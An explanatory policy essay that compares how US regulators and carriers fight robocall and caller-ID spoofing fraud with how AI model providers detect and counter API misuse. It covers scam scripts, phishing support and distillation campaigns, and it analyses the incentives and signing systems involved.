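# What telecom fraud enforcement teaches about policing AI API misuse

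## How do scam calls and abusive AI requests reach their targets?

Telecom fraud enforcement is the effort to keep fraudulent calls off the phone network by putting duties on the companies that carry them. A call from a computer to a mobile phone usually crosses several companies' networks, and a scammer needs all of them to pass it on. The main US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires phone companies to vouch for the numbers their callers display, check their customers, help trace suspect calls and refuse traffic from certain other companies.

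AI companies are now in a similar position to phone companies. They rent out access to models, or to the computers that run them, and a few of their customers use that access for fraud, hacking or theft. Governments and the public increasingly expect AI companies to find these customers and cut them off. How much AI companies can learn from phone companies depends first on which firms stand between the abuser and the victim, and on what each firm can see.

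### Robocalls and the three statutes

A robocall is an automated or prerecorded phone call. Many are lawful, such as school closure announcements and pharmacy notices that a prescription is ready. People in the United States received about 4.2 billion robocalls and automated texts, lawful and unlawful, in April 2026, or roughly 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Reported losses to imposter scams exceeded $3.5 billion in 2025, though scammers most often made contact by text. About 90 percent of all robocalls appear to start inside the country, but a large share of the illegal ones, perhaps most, come from abroad.

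Scammers often combine a robocall with spoofing, which means falsifying the number shown on the recipient's phone. Spoofing, like robocalling, is not always wrong. A doctor who calls from a personal phone may display the office number.

Three federal statutes address robocalls and caller ID spoofing. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts automated and prerecorded calls, especially to mobile phones, unless the person called has consented or an exception applies. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits knowingly transmitting false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The TRACED Act of 2019 raised fines, gave the FCC more time to bring cases, and ordered it to require call signing and to register an industry body that traces calls. In February 2024, the FCC clarified that the TCPA's limits on artificial voices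 cover AI-generated voices (FCC, *Report to Congress on Robocalls*, 2025).

### The path of a scam call

On May 1, 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics got calls on their personal mobile phones from someone who claimed to work in the company's IT department. The caller wanted them to search for internal emails and forward them. The caller ID showed Blue-Grace's own toll-free number, but the phone company that serves that number found that no such calls had left its system, so the caller had spoofed the number. The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), a warning letter to one of the carriers, traces the calls through a firm named GUGUcompany, then TheSwissXperts, a provider with a Swiss business address, and then RGTN USA in New York before they reached the employees' phones.

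The originating provider is the company whose customer places the call. It has an account for that customer, with whatever name, address and payment details it chose to ask for, and it keeps a billing record of each call. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026), a proposed fine against the Florida carrier Voxbeam, cites records of this kind, which give the date and time of the call, the number shown and the number called. The name on the account may not identify the caller. When investigators asked the Czech provider Axfone who had placed a suspected bank-impersonation call, Axfone listed its customer as "Tyler Perry", the name of a famous American film-maker. In the Blue-Grace case, investigators did not get even a name, because GUGUcompany never answered the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), the industry body that traces suspect calls back from company to company. It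 remains unclear whether the caller was GUGUcompany's own customer or reached it through another firm.

Sometimes the originating provider's customer is itself a business that carries calls for others, which makes the real caller harder to identify. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay away from the Democratic primary. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used the services and equipment of Life Corp., which in turn used Lingo Telecom to put the calls on the public network. Voters received 9,581 of these calls, of which Lingo originated 3,978, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). The caller ID showed a number belonging to the spouse of a former state party chair, and neither of the couple had anything to do with the calls.

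The originating provider passes the call to intermediate providers, which carry it from one network to another. TheSwissXperts and RGTN were both intermediate providers. RGTN was also the gateway provider, because it was the US company that took in the calls from abroad. An intermediate provider knows which company handed it the call (its upstream neighbour) and which company it passed the call to (its downstream neighbour), as well as the number shown and the number called. It has no dealings with the caller, and in most cases it can learn who the caller is only by asking upstream.

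That can still be a lot of information when the calls come in bulk. Axfone, a Czech company, had been a Voxbeam customer since 2012 but had placed no calls through it since November 2018. Over three days starting March 31, 2025, it sent 60,873 calls to US numbers, displaying more than 2,800 different caller numbers. Many of those numbers belonged to Bank of America, Chase and other large banks. The FCC thought it unlikely that big American banks would route their calls through a Czech company. No single call would have looked odd, but Voxbeam could have found all the facts behind that suspicion (the dormant account, the sudden volume, the banks' numbers) in its own records or with a short search.

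The last company in the chain is the terminating provider, which delivers the call to its customer. It sees the same two numbers and which company handed it the call. If an earlier company signed the call, it also sees a grade for how well that company knew the caller. It is also the phone company a victim is most likely to complain to.

None of these companies normally knows what the caller says. The U.S. Code (2023) bars a company that offers phone service to the public from monitoring calls at random, except to check mechanical or service quality. According to the Congressional Research Service, signing covers only a call's routing data and cannot reveal the call's purpose or whether it is part of a scam. Evidence of what callers say comes from the receiving end. Some people report what they heard, and users of the call-blocking service YouMail can flag a scam voicemail, which YouMail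 then passes to the ITG. Verizon and the conferencing company ZipDX also run "honeypots", phone numbers that belong to no customer, so no one has consented to robocalls to them. The recordings that the FCC reviewed in the RGTN case came from calls to such numbers. In one, from January 2026, a voice claiming to be from the security department of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported an attempt to change the phone number on the listener's account and asked the listener to press one if someone else had made the attempt.

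### What counts as AI API misuse

The AI models discussed here produce text, code, speech or images in response to a request, called a prompt. A model provider is a company that sells access to such a model, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send prompts and receive answers. AI API misuse is any use of that access that harms another party and is either illegal or forbidden by the provider's terms. Abusers also use ordinary chat subscriptions, often alongside the API.

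Fraud is the form of AI misuse most like telecom abuse. A model can write the script for a scam call, hold the conversation, or supply the voice. Kramer's fake Biden call required an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150, according to Starks (2024), *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*. Starks, then an FCC commissioner, did not name the software, so the case shows that cloning a voice is cheap but not that a model provider's API was used. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a clearer case of misuse at a provider, a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. The report lists scams and fraud as one of seven kinds of harm that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new, so they are weak evidence of how common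 each kind is.

Other abusive requests are for help with hacking. In the same report, Anthropic describes a group that it links to the Russian state. The group used Claude to research and register web domains, set up the servers behind its phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening a way into their computers) and watch for victims who fell for them. More than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live operations, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026).

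Some API users also send requests to copy a model's abilities in bulk. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, known as distillation, is a common and legitimate technique that AI companies use with their own models. It becomes an attack when outsiders do it covertly to a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines such attacks as "covert, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the capabilities of one model" in order to reproduce them in another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, including over 13 million to MiniMax.

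### The path of an abusive request

A fraudster who wants a script like the one in the fake Coinbase call might ask a model for a short, polite message from a security department warning a customer about an account change. A bank's staff might make the same request.

The fraudster can open an account directly with the model provider, under a true or false name, or go through a reseller, a company that buys access and sells it on. Some resellers are ordinary businesses, but others exist to hide their customers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a US security advisory, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that get around the providers' regional bans, and aggregators that automatically obscure data about the user. The advisory concerns bulk copying, but the same channels carry other traffic.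 Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Such a reseller receives its customer's payment and can read the prompts and answers, because both pass through its machines.

The request then arrives at the model provider's API. The provider differs most from a phone company at this point, because its systems have to process the whole text of the prompt to answer it. The provider also has the account, the payment method, the internet address from which the request came and technical data about the request. Anthropic used such details to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. If the request came through a reseller, though, much of this information describes the reseller. The text is also not enough to establish the request's purpose. The fraudster's script reads like a bank's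 script, and a prompt that Anthropic gives as typical of the copying campaigns casts the model as an expert data analyst. That prompt looks innocent until variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Model providers often rent the computers on which they train or run models from another company, called a compute provider. The compute provider's customer is the model provider, so it has no direct relationship with the fraudster. It knows who rents its machines and how heavily they use them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, argues that they could probably tell from data they already collect whether a customer is training a model or running one for users. That ability falls far short of reading one prompt among millions. The roles can overlap, however, because large cloud companies also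 sell access to other firms' models. Anthropic found fraudulent accounts on those platforms as well as on its own API.

The model's answer returns to the fraudster by the same route as the request, which ends the AI companies' involvement. The fraudster records the script, loads it into a dialling program and sends the calls through an originating provider, after which they travel like any other scam call. The phone companies have no sign that a model wrote the script, and the model provider has no record of who hears it. The same is true of phishing emails and hostile code, except that an email service or a web host delivers them.

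In bulk copying, the abuser wants the model's answers themselves, and the direct victim is the model provider. Anthropic argues that the public is also at risk, because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making this argument.

### The two chains side by side

| | Scam call | Abusive AI request |
|---|---|---|
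| Parties | Caller, sometimes a reseller, originating provider, one or more intermediate providers, terminating provider, person called | User, sometimes a reseller, model provider, often a compute provider; then a separate channel (phone, email, web) to the victim |
| Records | Originating provider: customer account and billing record. Intermediate provider: neighbours, number shown, number called. Terminating provider: the same, plus its own customer's complaints | Reseller: its customer's payment, and the text that it relays. Model provider: account, payment method, internet address, full prompt and answer. Compute provider: its business customer and the volume of use |
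| Content | Not normally available to any carrier | Available to the model provider, though the purpose may stay unclear |
| Link to the victim | The number called is in the call records | Usually none, except in bulk copying |
| Number of firms | Thousands of phone companies | A few providers of the leading US models; an unknown number of resellers |
| Ease of entry | Easy for internet-phone companies and resellers; hard for companies that build networks | Hard for makers of leading models; easy for resellers |
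| Who suffers the harm | The person called, and the business or agency whose name or number the caller borrows | People and organisations outside the chain; in bulk copying, the model provider |

The evidence for the rows on numbers and entry is stronger for phone companies than for AI. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to correct or defend their entries in its Robocall Mitigation Database, where a provider must be listed before others may carry its calls. The order covered only companies with deficient filings, so the total is higher. The ITG came across 275 new providers in 2024 and 270 the year before, which the FCC attributes to how easily anyone can start a company that carries calls over the internet. Many such firms operate with minimal staff, rented servers, online sign-up and a virtual office. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI. The advisory from the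 NSA, CISA and FBI concerns four families of American models (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok), each from a different company. Building a rival to them is so expensive that, according to the agencies, six Chinese firms resorted to copying. Reselling access takes little more than a stock of accounts.

Scam callers and abusers of AI services both exploit the fact that each company sees only its own part of the traffic. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025), a proposal for sharing data about calls, notes that phone companies tend to run their defences separately. Illegal callers respond by changing their point of entry or spreading their calls over several providers. The American agencies describe the same tactic among the firms that copy AI models, including the use of software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

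An AI user can also bypass the model provider, whereas someone calling an ordinary phone number can't bypass the phone company. Makers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model themselves. If a fraudster rents that hardware, the only company between them and the model is the compute provider, which has a customer's name and a record of how much computing time they used but normally can't see the prompts. If the fraudster owns the hardware, there is no company between them and the model, and the first outsider to handle the script is the phone company that carries the call.

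## Why do intermediaries carry abuse that harms other people?

Voxbeam could have spotted the fake bank calls in its own records, and many other carriers could do the same. Whether they look depends largely on money, because every company in the chain earns something from the calls it passes on, while the people who answer them bear the losses.

### What a scam call earns

Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, an international call cost a dollar or more, and phone companies rounded each call up to a full minute. Wholesale rates to US mobile phones are now below one cent a minute and are available to callers almost anywhere in the world, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress that covers 2024. Competition also led providers to bill in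 six-second steps. At half a cent a minute, a six-second call billed this way costs a twentieth of a cent, a tenth of what it would cost if rounded up to a full minute. An industry of small VoIP (voice over Internet Protocol) companies, which provide phone service over the internet, now specialises in "dialer traffic", the calls that software places in bulk.

Carriers compete on price. Each hands the call to the next under a private contract and generally looks for the cheapest route, a practice called least-cost routing. *Scam Robocalls* (Saunders and Frascella, 2022), a report for two consumer and privacy groups, puts each provider's income at a fraction of a cent per answered call. Unanswered calls normally bring in nothing, because charges start when someone picks up. A scammer can therefore dial millions of numbers and pay only for the calls people answer, most of which last a few seconds.

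Carriers' income from scam calls has little to do with the harm the calls cause. Suppose one million people answer a scam call and each call lasts six seconds. At half a cent a minute, the carriers earn $500 for those 100,000 minutes. If one call in 100,000 costs a victim $1,000, ten victims lose $10,000, or $20 for every dollar the carriers take in. The $500 is revenue rather than profit, and several companies share it.

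The $1,000 loss is realistic, since scam-call victims reported a median loss of $1,200 to the Federal Trade Commission in 2021. The success rate is a guess, but a scam can be profitable at a much lower one. Saunders and Frascella estimate that one success in half a million calls more than pays for a campaign. At the prices above, that many calls would cost $250.

*Written Testimony of David Frankel* (Frankel, 2019) gave a US Senate committee a fuller example. Frankel runs ZipDX, one of the companies with honeypot numbers. A robocaller places 200,000 calls a day for about $400. About 200 people press one to speak to an agent, and 50 of them pay $100 each. Over 20 working days the robocaller collects $100,000, spends $20,000 on ten agents and $8,000 on calls, and keeps roughly $70,000. The originating provider passes about half of the $8,000 downstream and keeps $4,000. These figures are estimates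 for a typical operation, not accounts from a real one, but victims pay 25 times what the originating provider keeps, which is close to the ratio in the simpler example.

### Why small firms take the traffic and larger ones avoid it

An extra $4,000 a month matters to a two-person company, though not to Verizon. The FCC describes VoIP providers that compete on thin margins, rely on high volumes, and keep overheads low with rented servers and online sign-up. Frankel estimated that a provider originating 100 million robocalls a month could clear $50,000 to $100,000. Thirty such firms would have accounted for all the illegal robocalls Americans were then receiving, roughly three billion a month. Frankel called this business "free money", and many of these firms can avoid even the risk of an unpaid bill by demanding payment in advance.

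Some intermediaries seek out this business. Saunders and Frascella describe providers that advertise a different caller number for every call, which helps robocallers get past the blocking tools of companies downstream. Legitimate telemarketers usually want a small, stable set of numbers so that they can measure how well a campaign is doing. If the authorities catch one of these providers, its owners can reopen under another name.

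Intermediate providers with their own networks tend to dislike short calls, whether or not they are scams, because they use capacity that could carry more profitable traffic. Frankel told the senators that it is much easier to make money on calls that average two or twenty minutes than on calls of twenty seconds. Robocallers also don't stay customers for long. Carriers respond by vetting whom they serve and charging more.

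Two companies that sell calling capacity to businesses publish such charges. Twilio's *Voice Calls to North America Phone Numbers* (2021) allows the company to add 1.5 cents for each call of six seconds or less once such calls reach 20 percent of a customer's monthly total. Telnyx's *What Are Short Duration Calls* sets a fee of one cent per short international call when more than 15 percent of a customer's traffic is short. Telnyx's *Surcharge for High Abandoned Call Rates* adds a charge, in effect since November 2025, of half a cent for each call that the caller drops before anyone answers, if these exceed 20 percent of outbound calls.

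These fees look small but are large relative to the price of a call. Twilio's surcharge would add $15,000 to the cost of the million calls in the illustrative example, which is more than the scammer steals. The carrier would not need to know that the calls were fraudulent. However, honest callers whose calls are short also pay the fee, and a scammer can avoid it by moving to a provider that doesn't charge one or by making enough longer calls to stay under the threshold.

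Some providers seem to keep carrying scam calls even though they know about them. Their billing records show the signs: few answered calls, very short conversations, and a new caller number for almost every call. In a complaint against the intermediate provider Articul8, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that the company sent more than 17 million calls to one downstream provider in a single day. About 4.4 million were answered, for an average of 11 seconds. At half a cent a minute, the answered calls would have been worth about $4,000. Articul8 had also received 49 requests to help trace suspect calls. *Attorney General Clark Sues Avid Telecom Over Illegal Robocalls* (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2023) describes a later case, in which a coalition of states alleged that Avid Telecom kept sending scam calls after 329 notifications. If these allegations are right, both companies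 continued despite ample warning.

### When does screening pay?

A provider that cares only about profit will screen its traffic if

C + M < p × q × F

C is the cost of screening, including staff, software and the loss of any honest customers it drives away. M is the margin the provider loses by refusing bad traffic. On the other side, p is the chance that the authorities hold the provider to account, F is the size of the penalty, and q is the share of it they collect.

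Suppose a provider makes a profit of $75,000 a month from robocalls, the middle of Frankel's range, or $900,000 a year. Suppose also that screening would cost it another $100,000 a year, that it faces a $10 million fine if caught, and that its chance of being caught in any year is one in five. (The last three figures are invented.) Screening would then cost the provider $1 million a year, including the lost profit. If the government collects the whole fine, the expected penalty is $2 million a year, and the provider does better by screening. If the government collects a tenth, the expected penalty falls to $200,000, and the provider does better by carrying the calls. If the government collects nothing, the size of the fine makes no difference. The FCC reported that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties for robocall and spoofing violations in 2024.

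Raising the fine may not help much. A small company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger F only lowers q. The formula also overstates the benefit of screening, because it assumes a provider that screens will never face a penalty. In practice, some scam calls get through any filter. The right-hand side should be the amount by which screening reduces the expected penalty, which is smaller.

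Fines are not the only thing a provider can lose. Adding R for damage to its reputation and L for customers who leave gives

C + M < p × q × F + R + L

For the big carriers that deliver calls to the public, these two terms may be enough on their own. Frankel argued that robocalls cost such companies far more in complaints, countermeasures and general damage than they bring in. According to Saunders and Frascella, 70 percent of Americans don't answer calls from numbers they don't recognise, which makes phone service less valuable to everyone who buys it. The Global Leaders' Forum's *2025 GLF Fraud Report* (2025) surveyed about 30 large international carriers. Of these, 83 percent said unwanted traffic strongly reduces trust in carriers, and 63 percent said it strongly pushes customers towards internet calling and messaging apps.

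Large carriers have spent money on tools that block or label suspect calls. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud*, a position paper from the trade association that runs the ITG, presents these tools as evidence of industry leadership. The same paper opposes rules that would force "wasteful investments on ineffective solutions", including on older networks. Carriers with good reasons to screen calls can still resist a measure if they think it costs more than it achieves.

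A small originating provider has much less to lose. The people its customers defraud have never heard of it and can't take their business elsewhere. R may even be negative, since a reputation for asking no questions attracts robocallers. Screening can also cost a small company more per call, because it spreads the price of software and staff over less traffic. An executive of the call-analytics company TNS said that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus" from the largest ones, according to *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), a summary published by the mobile operators' association GSMA. TNS sells services to smaller carriers, but the point fits the rest of the evidence.

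Other carriers could supply the missing pressure to stop abuse. In the Global Leaders' Forum survey, 48 percent of carriers said that a company's compliance with the forum's code of conduct affects how likely they are to trade with it. A small provider that depends on one downstream partner would have to take that preference seriously if the partner cared more about the code than about price.

### Frauds in which the carrier loses money

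If incentives explain why carriers tolerate scam calls, carriers should act faster against frauds that cost them money. In one of many such frauds, criminals break into a business's phone system and use it to call expensive destinations, often with software that can place many calls quickly. This is a common way to commit international revenue-share fraud, in which the fraudster receives part of the charge for calls to a high-priced number. The business disputes its bill, but its phone company may still owe the next carrier for the calls.

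*The Telecom Fraud Landscape in 2026*, by TNS, reports that the Communications Fraud Control Association's latest industry survey put global fraud losses at $41.82 billion in 2025, up from $38.95 billion in 2023. The two largest categories were subscriptions opened under a true or stolen identity ($5.31 billion) and subscriptions opened by people who never meant to pay ($4.89 billion). Every operator surveyed had a fraud management system, and 97 percent had a dedicated fraud team. Three quarters used machine learning or other AI to detect fraud, twice the share in 2023. The total includes more than carriers' own losses, because it also counts phishing and social-engineering scams, whose victims are often subscribers.

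The Global Leaders' Forum asked carriers separately about fraudulent traffic and about "unwanted traffic", meaning spam, robocalls and phishing calls. Of the carriers, 88 percent said fraudulent traffic was a top or strategic priority, and the first reason they gave was financial. Only 48 percent said they were taking significant action against unwanted traffic. The gap between these answers proves little because the questions were different.

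Trends in particular frauds make a better test, and the results are mixed. Text messaging fits the theory. Half of the carriers reported high losses from artificially inflated traffic, in which fraudsters generate masses of fake messages that someone in the chain has to pay for. Carriers responded with real-time detection and sometimes withheld payment. The share of carriers that saw high volumes of this traffic fell by 9 or 12 percentage points in a year (the forum gives both figures), to just over half. Over the same year, the share that saw high volumes of phishing texts rose from 52 to 61 percent. Only 26 percent of carriers said that phishing texts cost them a lot, while more than half said that their users suffered heavily.

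Voice calls fit the theory less well. The share of carriers reporting high volumes of revenue-share fraud rose from 48 to 67 percent, even though most of them said it was costing them heavily. The share reporting high volumes of spam calls rose by the same amount, from 61 to 80 percent. One carrier suggested that revenue-share fraud persists because attackers switch to new numbers. Carriers also reported a stronger industry focus on fraud that hurts end users, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Most of these questions drew about 28 answers, so a change of ten points represents only about three companies.

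Neither survey measured how quickly carriers respond, so the claim that they act faster when their own money is at stake remains untested. The surveys do show that carriers have a remedy for revenue-share fraud that doesn't work against bank-impersonation scams. A carrier that suspects revenue-share fraud can dispute the bill and refuse to pay the next company, which cuts off the fraudster's income. Nearly half of the carriers recovered more than 40 percent of the sums they disputed. Withholding payment doesn't stop a bank-impersonation scam, because the victim pays the scammer by bank transfer or gift card and the money never appears on a phone bill. Unless the law makes phone companies compensate victims, the theft doesn't appear in their accounts either.

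### Do AI companies have better motives?

The losses from AI misuse divide in a similar way. If someone uses stolen credentials to run up a bill on another customer's account, the provider has supplied the computing time, and the real customer will probably refuse to pay. Customers who never intended to pay leave the provider with the same cost. A rival that copies a model, as in the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026, takes something the provider spent heavily to build. The provider has reason to fight all three without pressure from a regulator. But a fraudster who pays on time for help with scam scripts costs the provider nothing, and the losses fall on the scam's victims.

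The screening condition works out differently for a model provider than for a small phone company, though. The margin at stake is tiny. Carriers earn a little from each of the million calls in the illustrative example, but the model provider earns the price of one short script, which the scammer can reuse in all of them. Refusing that customer costs almost nothing in lost sales. (A fraudster who uses a model to hold live conversations with victims is worth more, because usage then grows with the number of calls.)

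Telling scammers apart from honest customers is the larger cost. If a provider refuses both a scammer and a bank because their requests look the same, it loses the bank to a competitor. Scam robocalls burden a phone network in a way that long conversations do not, so a carrier that discourages them with a short-call surcharge for its own reasons also protects the public. Model providers have no equivalent of this surcharge, because a scam script takes no more computing than an honest one.

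Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the leading model providers already have strong motives to stop abuse. These few companies have valuable brands and large business customers, and they can't close and reopen under another name as a small VoIP company can. They can also afford to pay a fine, so q would be close to one. Their public commitments to safety make any failure more embarrassing.

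Some recent evidence supports this. Anthropic disrupted a network of fake dating apps that took money from the apps' users, not from Anthropic. A company that protected only its own revenue would have had little reason to look for the operators, and even less to publicise the case. In this respect Anthropic resembles the large carriers that invest in blocking because they value their reputation more than the traffic.

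But a list of successes can't show how much fraud the company missed. The company also hasn't published how its spending on finding scammers compares with its spending on finding copiers. Three US agencies issued a joint advisory about the copying campaigns, in addition to the company's own reports. The advisory may reflect the agencies' concern about China more than the providers' financial interest, so it is weak evidence that providers neglect other harms.

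Reputation also works only if people can connect the harm to the company. Someone who loses money to a phone scam has no way to know whether a model wrote the script, or which one. The fake Biden calls were among the most publicised uses of a cloned voice. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and settled with Lingo, but its report to Congress doesn't name the maker of the voice software. Even carriers may have little idea how common deepfake robocalls are. In the Global Leaders' Forum's survey, 81 percent reported low or medium volumes, but carriers don't normally hear the calls they carry.

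The same difficulty weakens the motive that regulation provides. The Global Leaders' Forum points to the European Union's AI Act and to proposals in the United States as sources of transparency duties and penalties for AI-generated fraud. The proposal the FCC described in its report would require callers to disclose their use of an AI-generated voice, but a scammer will ignore that duty. For the model provider, p stays low unless investigators can trace a script or a voice back to the account that produced it.

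Resellers of model access have the weakest motives to stop abuse. Like the small VoIP firms, they can start cheaply and earn money from whatever traffic they carry. The proxy network that Anthropic uncovered had no public reputation to protect. If the model provider closes the network's accounts, the operator can open others, though this costs more when it is harder to pass as a new customer.

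## Did mandatory caller authentication work?

A provider that carries scam calls has little to fear from regulators or trading partners if nobody can trace the calls to it. Spoofing helps hide the source because the number on the screen points to someone else. Congress addressed this in the TRACED Act by ordering the FCC to make phone companies sign their calls, which means attaching data that other companies can check. The signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, is named after two sets of technical standards. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) defines the signature, and SHAKEN specifies how phone companies apply it.

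### How a phone company signs a call

A phone company needs a certificate before it can sign calls. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a set of draft rules from May, describes how it gets one. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions. Another firm, iconectiv, applies them and issues a token to each phone company that qualifies. The company takes its token to one of 11 approved Certification Authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so the company has to present the token again to renew, and the Governance Authority can revoke the token.

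Each certificate goes with a pair of linked keys. The company signs data with its private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that company and that nobody has altered the data since, but can't use the public key to forge a signature.

Suppose a dental clinic calls a patient. The clinic's phone company, the originating provider, writes a short record containing its own name, the clinic's number and a grade for how well it knows the caller. It signs the record and puts it in the message that sets up the call, together with the location of the public key. Intermediate providers pass the message along. The patient's phone company, the terminating provider, fetches the key and checks the signature.

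The grade, or attestation level, has three possible values:

- A (full): the provider put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number shown.
- B (partial): the provider put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the customer's right to the number.
- C (gateway): the provider has no relationship with the caller, as when a US company takes in a call from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for an A or a B.

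The clinic's calls should get an A if its phone company also assigned it the number. If the clinic got the number from a different company, its calls would normally get a B, even though nobody is spoofing the number.

The terminating provider may block a call that has a valid signature or deliver one that has none. Its software weighs the grade along with other signs, then delivers the call, labels it as likely spam or blocks it. Calls with an A are more likely to get through, according to the Congressional Research Service, and often appear on the phone with a "verified" mark. An A is therefore worth money to a robocaller, and the robocaller is a paying customer of the company that decides whether to give it.

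The cryptography establishes which company signed the call. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), a paper proposing a different method, points out that everyone downstream still has to trust the grade that company gave it.

### The deadlines and the old networks

The FCC adopted its first signing rules in March 2020. Large originating and terminating providers had to comply by June 30, 2021. Small providers without their own network equipment had until June 30, 2022. Gateway providers and small providers with their own equipment had until June 30, 2023. By the end of 2023, the duty covered nearly every company in the chain. Canada's regulator told phone companies to start signing calls by November 30, 2021, according to *Robocalls* (2026), a study of cross-border scam calls.

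These deadlines applied only to networks that run on the internet protocol (IP). Many smaller carriers still have older switching equipment that can't carry a signature. A signed call loses its signature if it passes through this equipment even once. The provider delivering a call can't tell whether an unsigned call comes from a scammer or from a rural pharmacy whose phone company has not upgraded, so it can't simply block all unsigned calls.

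In one workaround, the originating provider sends the signed record over the internet to a shared server while the call travels over the old circuits. A company further along the route retrieves the record and reattaches it to the call. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* examines this method. One version works only if every pair of connected companies on the route agrees to use the same server. The FCC has proposed giving owners of old networks two years to convert to IP or adopt a workaround of this kind, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. In the meantime, a small carrier saves money by not upgrading, and the people harmed are served by other companies.

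### How many calls arrive with a signature

The largest carriers sign most of the calls they send each other. In 2025, 85 percent of the traffic between them was signed, and 93 percent of the signed calls had an A, according to TNS figures that GSMA published. The signed share between smaller carriers was 17.5 percent. A later report, TNS (2026), puts the shares at about 85 percent for the largest carriers and 20 percent for the smaller ones. The large carriers' share was already 85 percent in 2023, according to TNS (2024). TNS sells a service that moves small carriers to IP, so it has a reason to stress how far behind they are, but other counts also find large gaps.

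The Congressional Research Service estimates that about 45 percent of all traffic is "fully signed". That phrase normally means an A grade, but the figure probably covers all three grades. TransNexus, which sells signing software, counts the signed calls that reach its customers. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) gives 44.5 percent for calls with any grade. Five months later, the share with an A was only 33.7 percent, a record high.

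The share of calls that arrive signed has also fallen at times. In TransNexus' sample, it fell from October 2024 and stood at 38.2 percent in July 2025, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025). A year later it had recovered to 54.3 percent, the highest in more than five years of counting, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), but nearly half the calls still arrived unsigned five years after the first deadline.

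### Wrong grades

If companies graded honestly, a bad grade would be a useful warning. To some extent it is. In July 2026, TransNexus classed 1.7 percent of calls with an A as robocalls, against 5.2 percent of those with a B and 8.7 percent of those with a C. A call with a C was thus about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. (Some of these robocalls were presumably lawful.)

TransNexus also looked separately at the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls in their traffic. These companies gave an A to 98.6 percent of their calls. The grade is therefore useless for judging a call from one of them, and the company's name is a much better warning.

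Evidence from traced calls supports the same conclusion. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises what the Industry Traceback Group told the FCC about its work that year. In 65 percent of tracebacks, the originating provider had signed the suspect call. About 75 tracebacks involved a spoofed number with an A grade. About 45, which may partly overlap with those 75, involved spoofed calls with an A grade from a hacked calling platform. In about 1,000 cases, a company further downstream had supplied an A or a B, although only the originating provider may give those grades under the standard. Some signatures came from companies that weren't on the call's route, and a few providers kept signing with revoked certificates.

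These counts cover only calls that someone already suspected, so they can't show how often phone companies misgrade calls in general, but they show that scammers often have a provider willing or careless enough to sign their calls. The 65 percent figure is also partly good news, because investigators can use the signature on a scam call to find out which company to ask.

Estimates of how many bad calls carry an A-level attestation vary widely. The figures below come from TNS's 2026 report and from FCC-cited submissions by TNS, the American Bankers Association and the caller-identity company Numeracle.

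| Who counted | Calls examined | Grades found |
|---|---|---|
| TNS, 2026 | Confirmed spoofed calls | 17 percent had an A |
| Numeracle, 2025 | Illegal calls | 48 percent had an A |
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half had an A or a B |
| TNS, first half of 2025 | Calls showing invalid numbers | About 8 percent had an A at certain top-tier carriers, 57 percent at other carriers |

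The samples differ too much for an average to be meaningful. The illegal calls in Numeracle's sample, for example, are not necessarily spoofed. A scammer who rents a real number from a phone company and calls from it may be fully entitled to an A grade. Scammers can also use a SIM box, a device that holds many mobile SIM cards, to place calls from inside a mobile carrier's network. The carrier then treats these as calls from its subscribers and grades them accordingly.

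An A on a call from an invalid number is harder to excuse. It is always wrong, because nobody has the right to call from a number that no company has assigned. The difference between the two groups of carriers also fits the previous section's findings about their incentives.

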